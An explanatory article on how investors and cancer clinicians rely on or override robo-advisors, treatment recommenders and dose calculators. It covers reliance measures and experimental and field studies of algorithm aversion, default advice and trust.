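# How investors and cancer clinicians respond to automated advice

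## What automated advisers do and how reliance on them is measured

Automated advice is a recommendation that software produces for one person from data about that person. Investors get it from robo-advisors, which use a client's answers about goals and risk to recommend a portfolio or manage one automatically. Cancer clinicians get it from treatment recommenders, which propose a treatment, a dose or a radiotherapy plan for a particular patient. People in both fields also ask questions of general-purpose language-model chatbots such as ChatGPT. Recipients can usually follow, change or ignore the advice, and economists, psychologists and medical researchers study which they do and what happens as a result.

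The first robo-advisors appeared after the financial crisis of 2008. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, name Betterment and Wealthfront as pioneers that took on clients with too little money for a traditional adviser. The large incumbents Vanguard and Charles Schwab followed, and by 2019 robo-advisors in the United States managed more than $600 billion. Treatment recommenders are more varied, ranging from a one-line dosing formula to a radiotherapy planning system.

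### From questionnaire to portfolio

New clients begin with an online questionnaire, which firms typically use to ask about their goals, investment horizon, income, other assets and tolerance for risk, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers. Wealthfront, for example, asked clients how they would react to a large loss in a falling market, and whether they cared more about gains, avoiding losses or both equally, according to *Robo-advising* (2019). Software then converts the answers into a risk score or a category such as "conservative". Each category has its own model portfolio, usually a mix of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares and mostly track an index).

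Most firms derive these portfolios from mean-variance analysis, Capponi and colleagues report. The method trades expected return against variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. Suppose the client can hold only a share fund and a safe deposit. Write μ for the fund's expected return, r for the deposit rate, σ² for the variance of the fund's return and γ for the client's aversion to risk. The software looks for the fraction w in shares that maximises

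w(μ − r) − (γ/2)w²σ²

and the solution is w = (μ − r) / (γσ²). If shares should earn 5 percentage points more than the deposit, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), a client with γ = 2.5 should hold 50% in shares and a client with γ = 5 should hold 25%. Real services spread the money over more funds, but in this simple case a firm that misjudges a client's risk aversion by a factor of two also gets the share allocation wrong by a factor of two.

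Measuring risk aversion is the weak step. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, review audits of US and European platforms from roughly 2018 to 2020. The auditors found that the questionnaires were short and that some questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category. Platforms that gave a client the same risk label could still recommend substantially different portfolios. The SEC also warns that some robo-advisers consider only limited information, and tells investors to check whether the service takes account of credit card debt, a house or accounts held elsewhere. A client with high-interest debt that the questionnaire left out may have good reason to reject the recommended portfolio.

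Once the money is invested, price changes move the portfolio away from its target mix. IFEC's *Rebalancing or not rebalancing?*, a page from Hong Kong's investor-education body, notes that a portfolio that starts at 60% shares and 40% bonds can drift to 70% or even 80% shares in a boom. For example, if the shares double while the bonds stay flat, $60 of shares becomes $120 in a portfolio of $160, which is 75%. Rebalancing then means selling $24 of the shares and buying bonds with the proceeds, which restores the 60/40 split and the level of risk the client originally accepted.

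People still do some of the work in automated investment services. *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems* (Rühr, Streich and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 services from the United States, Europe and Australia. All 30 used an algorithm to develop the portfolio proposal, 83% fully automated the risk profile and 70% fully automated rebalancing. But at 80% of the services, people chose which funds the algorithm could pick from, and two thirds gave the client some say over the risk profile.

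### Who approves the trades

Services that use the same portfolio mathematics can differ greatly in which decisions they leave to the client. The word "robo-advisor" ordinarily covers both services where the investor approves every trade and those where the investor approves a plan once and the software then trades without further input. In *Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto and Rossi (2020) suggest keeping "robo-advisor" for the first kind and calling the second "robo-manager".

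*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies a French service that only makes recommendations. It proposes a portfolio to members of employee savings plans when they sign up, and later emails them if their portfolio has moved too far from its target. The employee then decides whether to rebalance. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment firm, describes a similar arrangement in a disclosure to clients. The client sees a message about the drift and has to start the rebalancing, and Wealthsimple says it does not assess whether that decision suits the client.

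A robo-manager's decisions take effect unless the client objects, and the client can change the risk setting within limits. Wealthfront allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged people who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager. Capponi and colleagues offer a rationale for such limits. Clients tend to overstate their fear of risk after the market falls and understate it after a rise, so a firm that consults them constantly records these temporary reactions, while a firm that rarely consults them relies on outdated information. In their model, some intermediate frequency of consultation gives the best fit to the client's real preferences.

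Regulators have had to decide how much client consent automated trading requires. In 2017, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed to stop requiring a client's prior approval for every rebalancing transaction (Conventus Law, 2017). *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) described a process in which the client accepts a portfolio, the software may send the orders to a broker, and it later adjusts the holdings to keep them on target. Some services add an explicit veto. On Zoe Financial's platform, automatic rebalancing proposals go ahead unless the client's human adviser rejects them before execution, typically by noon.

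Hybrid advice, which the SEC says is sometimes called "bionic", combines an automated portfolio with access to a human adviser. At Vanguard Personal Advisor Services, clients can discuss their preferences with an adviser, who can manually override some of the algorithm's allocations. D'Acunto and Rossi think the human adviser matters most at sign-up, in complicated planning tasks, and in falling markets when frightened clients want to sell. Hybrid advice makes reliance harder to measure. If a client calls an adviser during a crash and then stays invested, researchers cannot tell from the account record whether the client trusted the software or the adviser.

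### How treatment recommenders work

Guideline-matching software finds the treatments that published guidelines recommend for a patient's cancer. Professional bodies publish these guidelines, which link the type and stage of a cancer, its genetic markers, and the patient's earlier treatment and general health to one or more suitable treatments. The software takes these facts from the medical record, or a clinician types them in. For a patient with metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer whose tumour carries a common mutation in the EGFR gene, the match would be a drug that blocks the EGFR protein. Some products also rank the options using past cases or expert ratings. A clinician sees the list on screen. The oncologist, or a tumour board (a meeting of specialists that agrees on a plan for each patient), chooses what to offer, and the patient accepts or refuses it. The match can be wrong if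 the record is incomplete or the guideline is out of date, and the guidelines may not cover a patient with two serious illnesses.

A radiotherapy plan generator works out how to deliver radiotherapy once that treatment has been chosen. Clinicians outline the tumour and the healthy organs around it on a scan, and the radiation oncologist prescribes a dose. In one common design, a model trained on earlier patients' plans predicts how much the dose to those organs can be limited, and an optimiser then searches for beam settings that deliver the prescribed dose to the tumour while keeping the organs below their dose limits. The generator produces a three-dimensional dose map and instructions for the treatment machine. A treatment planner usually sees the plan first and may adjust it, a medical physicist checks it, and the radiation oncologist approves it. Overrides are often partial, because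 the planner can keep most of the plan and change the dose to one organ.

Dose recommenders produce a number. The simplest use a formula, such as Calvert's for carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys:

dose in mg = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate in ml per minute + 25)

With a target exposure of 5, a patient with a filtration rate of 75 gets 500 mg and a patient with a rate of 35 gets 300 mg. More elaborate tools use each patient's blood counts, drug levels or tumour markers to update their estimate and propose the next dose. The prescriber reviews the proposal and decides on the dose, and a pharmacist usually checks the order.

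A chatbot doesn't require users to fill in a fixed form and need not follow any particular guideline. It generates text from patterns in its training data and from whatever the user supplies, and the same case worded differently can produce different advice. An oncologist may paste in a case summary and treat the reply as one more opinion. A patient may ask the same question at home, where no clinician sees the exchange. The patient cannot prescribe chemotherapy but can refuse it, delay it or ask for another treatment. An investor with a brokerage app depends on fewer people and can act on a chatbot's answer immediately.

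### What each measure counts

Adoption is the share of people offered a service who take it up. According to Bianchi and Brière, the French savings service had been offered to 646,884 employees by November 2018, and 14,635 (2.3%) had subscribed. About 190,000 had begun to sign up, so most of those who looked closely at the service still declined it. Adoption also determines whose later behaviour can be studied, and the subscribers' behaviour may be a poor guide to what the other employees would do with the same alerts.

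Reliance is the degree to which a person's final decision moves to, or stays with, the machine's recommendation. An override is a final decision that departs from a recommendation the person has seen, and the override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations seen. Suppose a firm sends 100 alerts recommending that clients rebalance, clients open 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 clients decide against rebalancing. The override rate is 25%. Counting every alert without a trade as an override would give 70%, because it would include the 60 alerts that clients never opened.

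Inertia can inflate measured reliance as well as measured overrides. Gamba and colleagues cite evidence that investors who had previously held only shares stayed at one platform's default of 50% shares, and that first-time users were the least likely to change it. These clients followed the recommendation in the sense that they kept the allocation the software gave them, but they may not have considered whether to accept it.

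Concordance is the share of cases in which software and clinicians, usually deciding separately, choose the same treatment. It measures agreement, not reliance, when the clinicians have not seen the software's output. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since both can make the same mistake or choose different treatments that are equally defensible. Some agreement also occurs by chance. If clinicians and software each choose chemotherapy in 80% of cases and surgery in the rest, at random, they will agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. In this example, an observed concordance of 84% would give a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

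For decisions that come as numbers, psychologists use the weight on advice. The person makes a first judgement, sees the advice and then makes a final judgement:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

An investor first puts 40% of a portfolio in shares, sees a recommendation of 70% and settles on 55%. The weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5, so the investor moved half the distance. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the investor adopted it fully. The weight is below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when someone overshoots it.

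If the first judgement equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When an investor starts at 70%, sees a recommendation of 70% and stays there, researchers cannot tell whether the investor trusts the software completely or ignores it. Small gaps between the first judgement and the advice can also distort the weight. With the same recommendation, an investor who moves from 69% to 72% gets a weight of 3. Dropping such cases leaves a sample that over-represents people who initially disagreed with the advice. The formula also needs a scale with intermediate values, such as a share allocation or a drug dose. No treatment lies halfway between surgery and chemotherapy, so for that choice researchers can only count how many people switch to the advised option after first choosing another.

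The same average on this measure can reflect different behaviour. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual mean at 0.2 to 0.3. They model advice-taking in two stages, in which a person first declines the advice, adopts it outright or compromises, and only those who compromise then choose a weight in between. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from three who adopt it fully and seven who ignore it. A firm or hospital would want to handle those two groups differently.

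### When overriding helps

None of these measures shows whether the person was right to follow the advice. For example, a machine might be right in 80 of 100 cases, and people might override it in 20 of the 100. In this example, overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and overriding right advice always leads to a wrong one.

| | 15 overrides correct errors, 5 spoil right answers | 5 overrides correct errors, 15 spoil right answers |
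| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 75 | 65 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 15 | 5 |
| Right advice overridden | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 | 15 |
| Right decisions in total | 90 | 70 |

The override rate is 20% in both columns, but the final decisions include ten more right ones than the machine would have achieved alone in the first column and ten fewer in the second. With the same override rate, the total could range from 60 right decisions, if every override rejects good advice, to 100, if the overrides fall exactly on the machine's 20 errors. A hospital's override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether its oncologists are mostly correcting the machine's errors or mostly rejecting good advice.

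Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so describing it takes both the share of correct recommendations people follow and the share of errors they catch. In the first column, people follow 75 of the 80 correct recommendations (94%) and catch 15 of the 20 errors (75%). In the second, they follow 81% and catch 25%. These figures count all errors equally, even though catching fifteen slightly low doses would not make up for missing one tenfold overdose.

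Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice. A low weight on the algorithm's advice is not enough to show aversion, because people also discount advice from humans. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), respondents tended to place more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's. If investors give a weight of 0.25 to both a robo-advisor and a human adviser of the same quality, their low weight on the robo-advisor is not algorithm aversion. A study therefore has to include a human adviser for comparison, and experiments that do so have produced mixed results.

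Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a dose recommender proposes a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, and the prescriber signs the order even though a laboratory report showing kidney failure is open on the same screen. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples and nobody could have known, following the recommendation would be a mistake but not automation bias. The same clinician can show aversion in one task and automation bias in another, so their average reliance across tasks can seem appropriate even when both problems are present.

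### Whether anyone finds out who was right

To tell good overrides from bad ones, researchers need to know what the rejected advice would have led to. In finance they often can, because market prices are recorded for portfolios the client did not hold as well as for the one they did, and one saver's trades are too small to have moved those prices. Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers' actual returns with what they would have earned if the software had rebalanced automatically. Leaving people in control cost them about 0.025% a year on average. Such a comparison still includes a good deal of luck, since a reckless portfolio can beat a prudent one for years, and a better return does not show which portfolio suited the client's goals.

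In oncology the rejected treatment leaves no such record. If a patient gets surgery instead of the recommended chemotherapy, nobody can observe how that patient would have done on chemotherapy. Comparing the patient with others who had chemotherapy can mislead, because clinicians tend to override for a reason. If they override the recommendation mainly for frail patients, those patients will do worse on average even if every override was wise. A randomised trial can show whether patients do better on average when clinicians have the software, but not whether any single override was right, and survival may take years to measure. Radiotherapy is a partial exception, because a physicist can use the same scan to calculate the dose a rejected plan would have delivered, though not whether the tumour would have come back.

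Medical researchers therefore mostly use measures other than patients' clinical outcomes. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI, 26 of which covered treatment decisions and planning. Only four of the 26 judged effectiveness by clinical outcomes, and those four dealt with asthma, sepsis, coronary angiography and surgical planning. The others used measures such as time saved, agreement with a reference answer, whether clinicians accepted or overrode the advice, and how useful they found the tool.

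## Laboratory and online experiments with investors

In an experiment, researchers can choose what advice people receive, how much of the adviser's record they see and what they earn from a good decision. Much of this research responds to *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants forecast outcomes such as MBA students' performance and US air traffic. They could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's, which in some experiments were their own. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when it had been more accurate than the human.

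Önkal and colleagues (2009) gave participants share price forecasts and attributed them either to a human expert or to a statistical method. Participants discounted the forecasts more heavily when they believed a statistical method had produced them.

Neither result necessarily carries over to investing. A forecaster who misses by a wide margin has probably forecast badly, but an investor may lose money even after making the best decision available. If people penalize algorithms for visible mistakes, investors will often penalize them for losses, most of which won't be the result of bad advice.

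### Choosing between a human manager and an algorithm

In a laboratory experiment on delegated investing, university students chose ten times between a fund run by an algorithm and a fund run by a person. Each choice covered six investment decisions. For each decision, the manager picked either a bond that paid €3 or a share that paid €5 or €1. The share paid €5 with a probability of 70% in a good state and 30% in a bad state. The two states were equally likely, nobody knew which one applied, and it stayed the same for all six decisions. The algorithm used Bayes' rule to update the probability of the good state after each result, then bought the security with the higher expected payoff. The human manager was the student in the session who had scored highest on tests of financial literacy and numeracy.

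Even the best choice often looks bad afterwards in this market. At the start, the share and the bond both have an expected payoff of €3. If the share pays €5 the first time, the probability of the good state rises to 70%, and the probability of another €5 is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The share's expected payoff is now €3.32, so buying it is right, but it will still pay €1 in 42% of cases.

When fees were equal, 56% of the students picked the algorithm at first, and 63% did by the last choice. They reacted strongly to past returns, especially the most recent ones, but didn't penalize the algorithm more than the human for losing decisions. Fees mattered more, with over 80% of participants picking the cheaper manager when fees differed.

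Participants therefore showed no sign of algorithm aversion, but the human alternative was a fellow student, and a professional fund manager at a bank might have attracted more of them. The student managers also did only slightly worse than the algorithm, so participants had little difference to notice. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) cites a further experiment, by Holzmeister and colleagues (2022), in which investors were more inclined to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. That experiment used a series of independent lottery choices rather than a portfolio managed over time.

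### Trading alone, with help, and then by choice

Many investors who reject a robo-advisor invest by themselves rather than hire a human advisor. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, studied the choice between trading alone and trading with an algorithm. Their 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three fictitious stocks for three weeks in the summer of 2020. A new trading round opened every eight hours, and participants traded from their own phones or computers. Each participant traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose whether to have the algorithm for the third week. About half had the algorithm in the first week. The experimenters paid each participant the value of their portfolio at the end of one randomly chosen week. Payments averaged €17.80, including €5 for taking part.

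Each stock was in a good or a bad state. Its price had a 70% chance of rising in the good state and a 30% chance in the bad state, and the state had an 80% chance of carrying over to the next round. A stock that had just risen was therefore worth keeping, and one that had just fallen was usually worth selling. Investors tend to sell winners too early and hold on to losers, a habit that economists call the disposition effect and that loses money in this market.

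However, it costs little per trade. Suppose an investor knows nothing about a stock, and its price then rises. The probability that the stock was in the good state is 70%, the probability that it will be in the good state next round is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, and the probability of another rise is 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 54.8%. Buying or keeping the stock is the better choice, but the price will rise again only slightly more than half the time.

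Each participant worked with one of two algorithms. The active one held stocks that were probably in the good state and sold the others, while the passive one made no trades. The algorithm made the decisions in every second round, and the participant made them in the rest. Only some participants could override the algorithm's decisions.

Gaudeul and Giannetti measured the disposition effect as the share of winning positions a person sold minus the share of losing positions they sold. Someone who sells 4 out of 10 winners and 1 out of 10 losers scores 0.3. The best strategy in this market scores about −0.5. In the first week, people trading alone averaged 0.088. The active algorithm lowered the score by 0.409 when participants had to accept its decisions and by 0.217 when they could override them, so allowing overrides cut the improvement by nearly half. The passive algorithm lowered it by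 about 0.1 in both versions.

People overrode the wrong algorithm more often, rejecting 21.9% of the active algorithm's decisions and 12.0% of the passive one's. A skilled trader would have left the active algorithm alone and often overridden the passive one, because doing nothing is frequently a mistake in this market.

In the third week, 37% of participants chose to keep an algorithm, fewer than the 55% who had shown a disposition effect when trading alone and would have gained even from the passive version.

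| Share who chose the algorithm | Could not override it | Could override it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive algorithm | 27% | 37% |
| Active algorithm | 40% | 43% |
| Both algorithms together | 33% | 40% |

The evidence that override powers attract users is weaker than the table suggests. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Fostering the adoption of robo advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021), the seven-point difference was not statistically significant in most versions of the model. The 2023 paper reports a significant effect of about eleven points among people who had used the algorithm in the second week, just before choosing. In that group, 41 of the 103 participants who could override the algorithm chose it, compared with 32 of the 109 who could not. By a simple test, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Among those who had used the algorithm in the first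 week, the gap was about three points.

Earlier performance made a clearer difference, but the result depends on how performance is measured. The next table divides participants into quarters separately by how often their own decisions turned out right, how often the algorithm's did, and how strong their disposition effect was.

| Quarter of participants | Take-up by own success | Take-up by algorithm's success | Take-up by disposition effect |
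| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 46% | 25% | 41% |
| Second | 36% | 37% | 40% |
| Third | 28% | 45% | 33% |
| Highest | 31% | 41% | 32% |

People whose own trades had gone badly were more likely to want help, yet those with the worst trading habits, who sold winners and kept losers, were less likely to want it. Both can be true because results depended heavily on luck. The algorithm made about 30 recommendations a week to each participant. If each has a 54.8% chance of being right, independently of the others, then in a given week about one user in four will see even the best possible algorithm get fewer than half right, and many of those users will reject it.

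The reasons participants gave are only partly consistent with this account. Of those who declined the algorithm, 40% said they liked to keep control, 25% thought it had reduced their performance and 18% said they had fun trading. Of those who took it, 48% believed it improved their performance, 17% said it freed their mind and 14% said it freed their time.

Participants could not choose a human adviser, so the low take-up is not evidence of algorithm aversion. Those who liked to trade or were overconfident might have turned down a human adviser just as readily.

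### Advice that takes effect by default

Gaudeul and Giannetti compared an algorithm that people could override with one they could not. In 2022, Lambrecht and colleagues compared advice that investors had to act on themselves, advice that took effect unless they objected, and no advice at all.

Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, told some of them that an algorithm would help, and invited everyone to join a ten-week investment market. About 80% signed up in each group, so the promise of advice did not attract more people. The market had 742 participants: 256 without advice, 242 with advice only, and 244 with advice that the software carried out each week unless the participant changed it. The researchers call this last version a "hard" robo-advisor, although Gaudeul and Giannetti use that term for an algorithm nobody can override.

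Each investor started with £50 and could change the portfolio once a week. Asset A was safe but lost 10% a week, like cash under extreme inflation. The returns on the other assets depended on which of three equally likely states came up. A pound in asset B became £2.80 in state 1 and 10p otherwise. Asset C, available from week 4, had the same payoffs, but its good state was state 2. Holding equal amounts of B and C therefore gave the same return in states 1 and 2, and removed a good deal of risk without lowering the expected return.

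Asset D, which arrived in week 7, was a trap, because a mix of assets A, B and C returned more in every state. A pound in D became £1.20 in states 1 and 2 and 36p in state 3, while a pound split into 40p in A, 30p in B and 30p in C became £1.23 and 42p respectively. One participant with the default version wrote to the experimenters that asset D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would overrule the software.

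Before the market opened, everyone had chosen one of five lotteries, and the researchers used each person's choice to estimate their risk aversion. The software then worked out the best portfolio for that level of risk aversion. To compare investors, Lambrecht and colleagues used the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a given investor would value as highly as a risky portfolio. The last row of the table shows how far investors' choices fell short of the best portfolio on this measure.

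| | No advice | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B against C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in asset D, weeks 7 to 10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Investors entirely in the safe asset, week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Average loss in certainty equivalent | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Advice alone saved investors £4.63, and carrying it out by default saved another £2.82. Telling people about the best portfolio kept most of their money out of asset D, and the default added almost nothing. But the default accounted for most of the improvement in rebalancing, which has to be done every week.

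The row on the safe asset needs careful reading because even the most cautious investors were advised to hold 93% in asset A from week 4, with the rest in B and C. An investor in the default version who never opened the website would count as still in the market with perhaps 7% of the money at risk, while someone without advice who moved that last 7% into A would count as having left.

Lambrecht and colleagues reported how far each portfolio was from the recommended one, rather than a simple rate at which people followed the advice. They calculated this distance as the sum of the squared differences in each asset's share. If the software recommends 76% in A and 12% each in B and C, the distance for an investor who holds only A is 0.24² + 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.086. The average distance was 0.16 with advice only and 0.06 with the default. In weeks when investors visited the website, it was 0.14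 and 0.09, so some of the difference remained among people who were paying attention. That comparison is less reliable because the default may have changed who chose to visit.

In the last week, 56% of investors in the default group visited the website, compared with 42% of those given only advice and 36% of those given no advice. About two thirds of the default group's visits were to check or confirm the allocation, and about one third were to change it. If those proportions held in the last week, roughly 19% of investors in the group overrode the recommendation, 37% visited but kept it, and 44% did not visit. Counting everyone who kept the recommended portfolio as having accepted it would put reliance at 81%, but more than half of those investors did not visit the website that week.

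The results also show a slight sign of the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues described. After a week in which every risky asset lost money, investors in the default group moved further from the recommendation, by 0.05 on the distance measure. Investors who received only advice showed no significant change. People may blame software for a loss when it placed the trade itself, or they may become more cautious after losing money. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

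The welfare figures depend on the lottery choice having measured risk aversion correctly. They treat following the advice as always best, so an investor who overrode it because the lottery choice had mismeasured their risk tolerance would count as making a mistake. The incentives were also small. The experimenters paid out the portfolios of 100 randomly drawn investors, so each person had about a 13% chance of being paid. The £7.45 advantage of default advice over no advice therefore had an expected value of about £1 for ten weeks of attention. People with their savings at stake might follow advice more diligently without a default, although real savers also leave many decisions unmade.

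### A human-like adviser

Some firms give their robo-advisors a name, a face and a conversational manner. Back, Morana and Spann (2021), in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*, tested how these features affect the disposition effect. Their chat program introduced itself as Charles, had a picture of a person and could make small talk. It was a purpose-built program from 2019 with one fixed investment rule, so the results may not apply to language-model chatbots.

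In a laboratory experiment, 195 participants traded six assets for ten rounds. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, and participants did not know which asset had which chance. About half the participants could consult an automated adviser called Charles, and the rest traded without help. Charles always recommended buying the asset with the highest price and selling any others. Since all six started at the same price, that asset was the most likely to have the best prospects. The researchers matched nearly every participant in one group with someone in the other who saw the same prices.

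The disposition effect averaged 0.06 without access to Charles and −0.07 with it. Always holding the highest-priced asset would have produced −0.45, so access to the advice moved participants about a quarter of the way to that value. Of the 97 participants who had access, 77 asked for advice at least once. The 97 earned an average of €7.57, compared with €7.40 for those without access.

Back and colleagues' explanation is that selling at a loss means admitting a mistake, and a human-like adviser gives the investor someone to blame. They note in support that participants with access sold a larger share of their losing positions (23% against 14%) but not a significantly different share of their winners. A simpler explanation is that Charles told people to sell low-priced assets, which had often lost money, so anyone who followed the advice would have sold more losers without blaming anybody.

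A second experiment compared Charles with a plain button that produced the same recommendations. Participants requested advice more often from the button, but they were more likely to follow the advice they requested from Charles. These differences offset each other, and the human-like features alone did not reduce the disposition effect. A firm that measured only how often clients followed the advice they requested would wrongly conclude that the face and name had reduced it.

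### A mathematical guarantee

Another way to win trust is to offer proof that the software works as intended. Ordinary testing checks a program on a limited number of cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a certain property for every possible input. For example, it can prove that a program never recommends a high-risk portfolio to a client who has said they want to avoid risk. The proof covers only that property, so it does not show that the portfolio will make money.

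Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group read about a robo-advisor with no quality assurance, a second about one certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation, and a third about one that was formally verified in the mathematical sense. The fourth group was given a certified human adviser.

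| | Robo-advisor, no assurance | Certified robo-advisor | Verified robo-advisor | Certified human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the three robo-advisors. Neither did the amounts invested, which varied enormously within each group (p = 0.54 comparing means, p = 0.42 comparing ranks). The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified robo-advisor than with the other two, which is the basis for the suggestion that proof might change how much people invest even if it doesn't change how much trust they report. But people tend to name round sums, so a median can jump by thousands of euros when a few of them pick the next one up. People did feel that they understood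 the robo-advisor better with the proof, with a score of 3.30 out of 5 against 2.95 without assurance.

The descriptions may have weakened the effect of verification and certification. Participants with the verified robo-advisor also read that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes, and those with the certified one read that certification did not ensure correct functioning. The adviser's reported returns affected trust much more. Trust differed substantially depending on whether participants learned that the adviser had made 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, even though the text partly attributed the result to market conditions.

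Tausch and colleagues also report that people invested significantly more with the human advisor, Müller, than with the robo-advisors. However, the sample size implied by that test matches a comparison with the uncertified robo-advisor alone, and Müller was certified. People invested on average about €5,200 more with him than with the certified robo-advisor, which is a fairer comparison. All of these sums were imaginary, and participants received the same small payment whatever they chose.

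### Why some experiments find aversion and others do not

The results look less contradictory once they are set beside the alternative that people had.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | A human's forecasts, sometimes one's own | People left the algorithm after seeing it err |
| Önkal and colleagues | A human expert's share-price forecasts | Statistical forecasts had less influence |
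| Delegated investing with students | A fellow student as manager | 56% chose the algorithm at first, 63% at the end |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | A human who invests for the client | More willingness to delegate to the algorithm |
| Gaudeul and Giannetti | Trading alone | 37% chose the algorithm |
| Tausch and colleagues | A certified human adviser | Somewhat less money for the robo-advisors |

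Overconfidence, enjoyment of the task and the wish for control discourage people from using an algorithm instead of their own judgement, but would also discourage them from using a human adviser. These motives affect both options about equally when people must delegate the decision to either an algorithm or another person, and investors in two of the experiments leaned towards the algorithm when given that choice. The human's status probably matters as well. Önkal's participants believed they were hearing from an expert, while the students in the delegated-investing experiment could choose only another student.

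The studies also differ in whether people had seen results. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement in several non-financial tasks before seeing how well either performed. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in algorithms after seeing their results. People in the investment experiments also reacted to poor results, but the students in the delegated-investing experiment reacted to a human manager's losses in the same way. This is consistent with a market where everybody can see that both human and algorithmic managers often lose money. A poor run can therefore drive clients away from a good robo-advisor even if they have no special prejudice against machines.

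The kind of task may contribute too. In their review of earlier research, Gaudeul and Giannetti note that people delegate more willingly to algorithms when a decision seems objective. Picking the security with the higher expected payoff is close to a calculation, but deciding how much of an inheritance to risk involves a person's plans and fears, so a human adviser may seem to have more to offer.

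The effect of financial stakes is harder to assess. Tausch and colleagues paid a flat fee, and the other experiments mostly paid sums small enough to ignore. Small rewards give people little reason to study an adviser's record or to follow a recommendation when doing so takes effort. They also let participants trade for fun at little cost. Neither Gaudeul and Giannetti nor Lambrecht and colleagues varied the size of the reward, so their results cannot show whether people would rely more or less on the same advice if a year's salary were at stake.

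## Randomised trials with bank and robo-advisor clients

Students and online volunteers may not treat financial advice as a bank's customers do. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to test whether its customers follow advice more readily when a banker has contributed to it. The customers invested money provided by the researchers. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, studied clients of a French robo-advisor as they chose a portfolio for their own savings.

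### Bankers with an AI risk rating

In 2021 the German bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, which can pay more than other fixed-income investments but lose money when borrowers default. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan: the amount, term, interest rate and monthly instalment, and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans left out of the training data.

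Twenty-seven bankers from two branches then judged ten loans each, drawn at random from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts, rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended for or against investing. After that they saw the AI's risk rating and could change both answers. The researchers picked one initial and one final recommendation from each banker and paid €10 for each that turned out correct.

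The bankers made the same recommendation as the AI in just under 60% of cases before seeing its rating and in 70% afterwards. The average gap between their risk ratings and the AI's narrowed from 1.4 levels to 0.9. The AI's rating influenced them, but they already agreed with it in most of these cases before they saw it.

The bankers saw only the AI's risk rating, not its recommendation, and the same rating can justify either answer, so the remaining 30% is not a clean measure of how often they overrode the AI. One of the loans was for €5,000 over three years at 19.99% interest. By the study's formula, €100 invested in it would become €172.76 if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower defaulted. The AI rated the risk "moderate", meaning a default probability between 40% and 60%. The expected payoff is €103.66 at 40%, slightly better than keeping the €100, and falls to €69.10 at 60%.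 The break-even point is about 42%, so a banker could fully accept the "moderate" rating and still advise against the loan. The AI recommended investing, while the bankers' most common final recommendation was not to.

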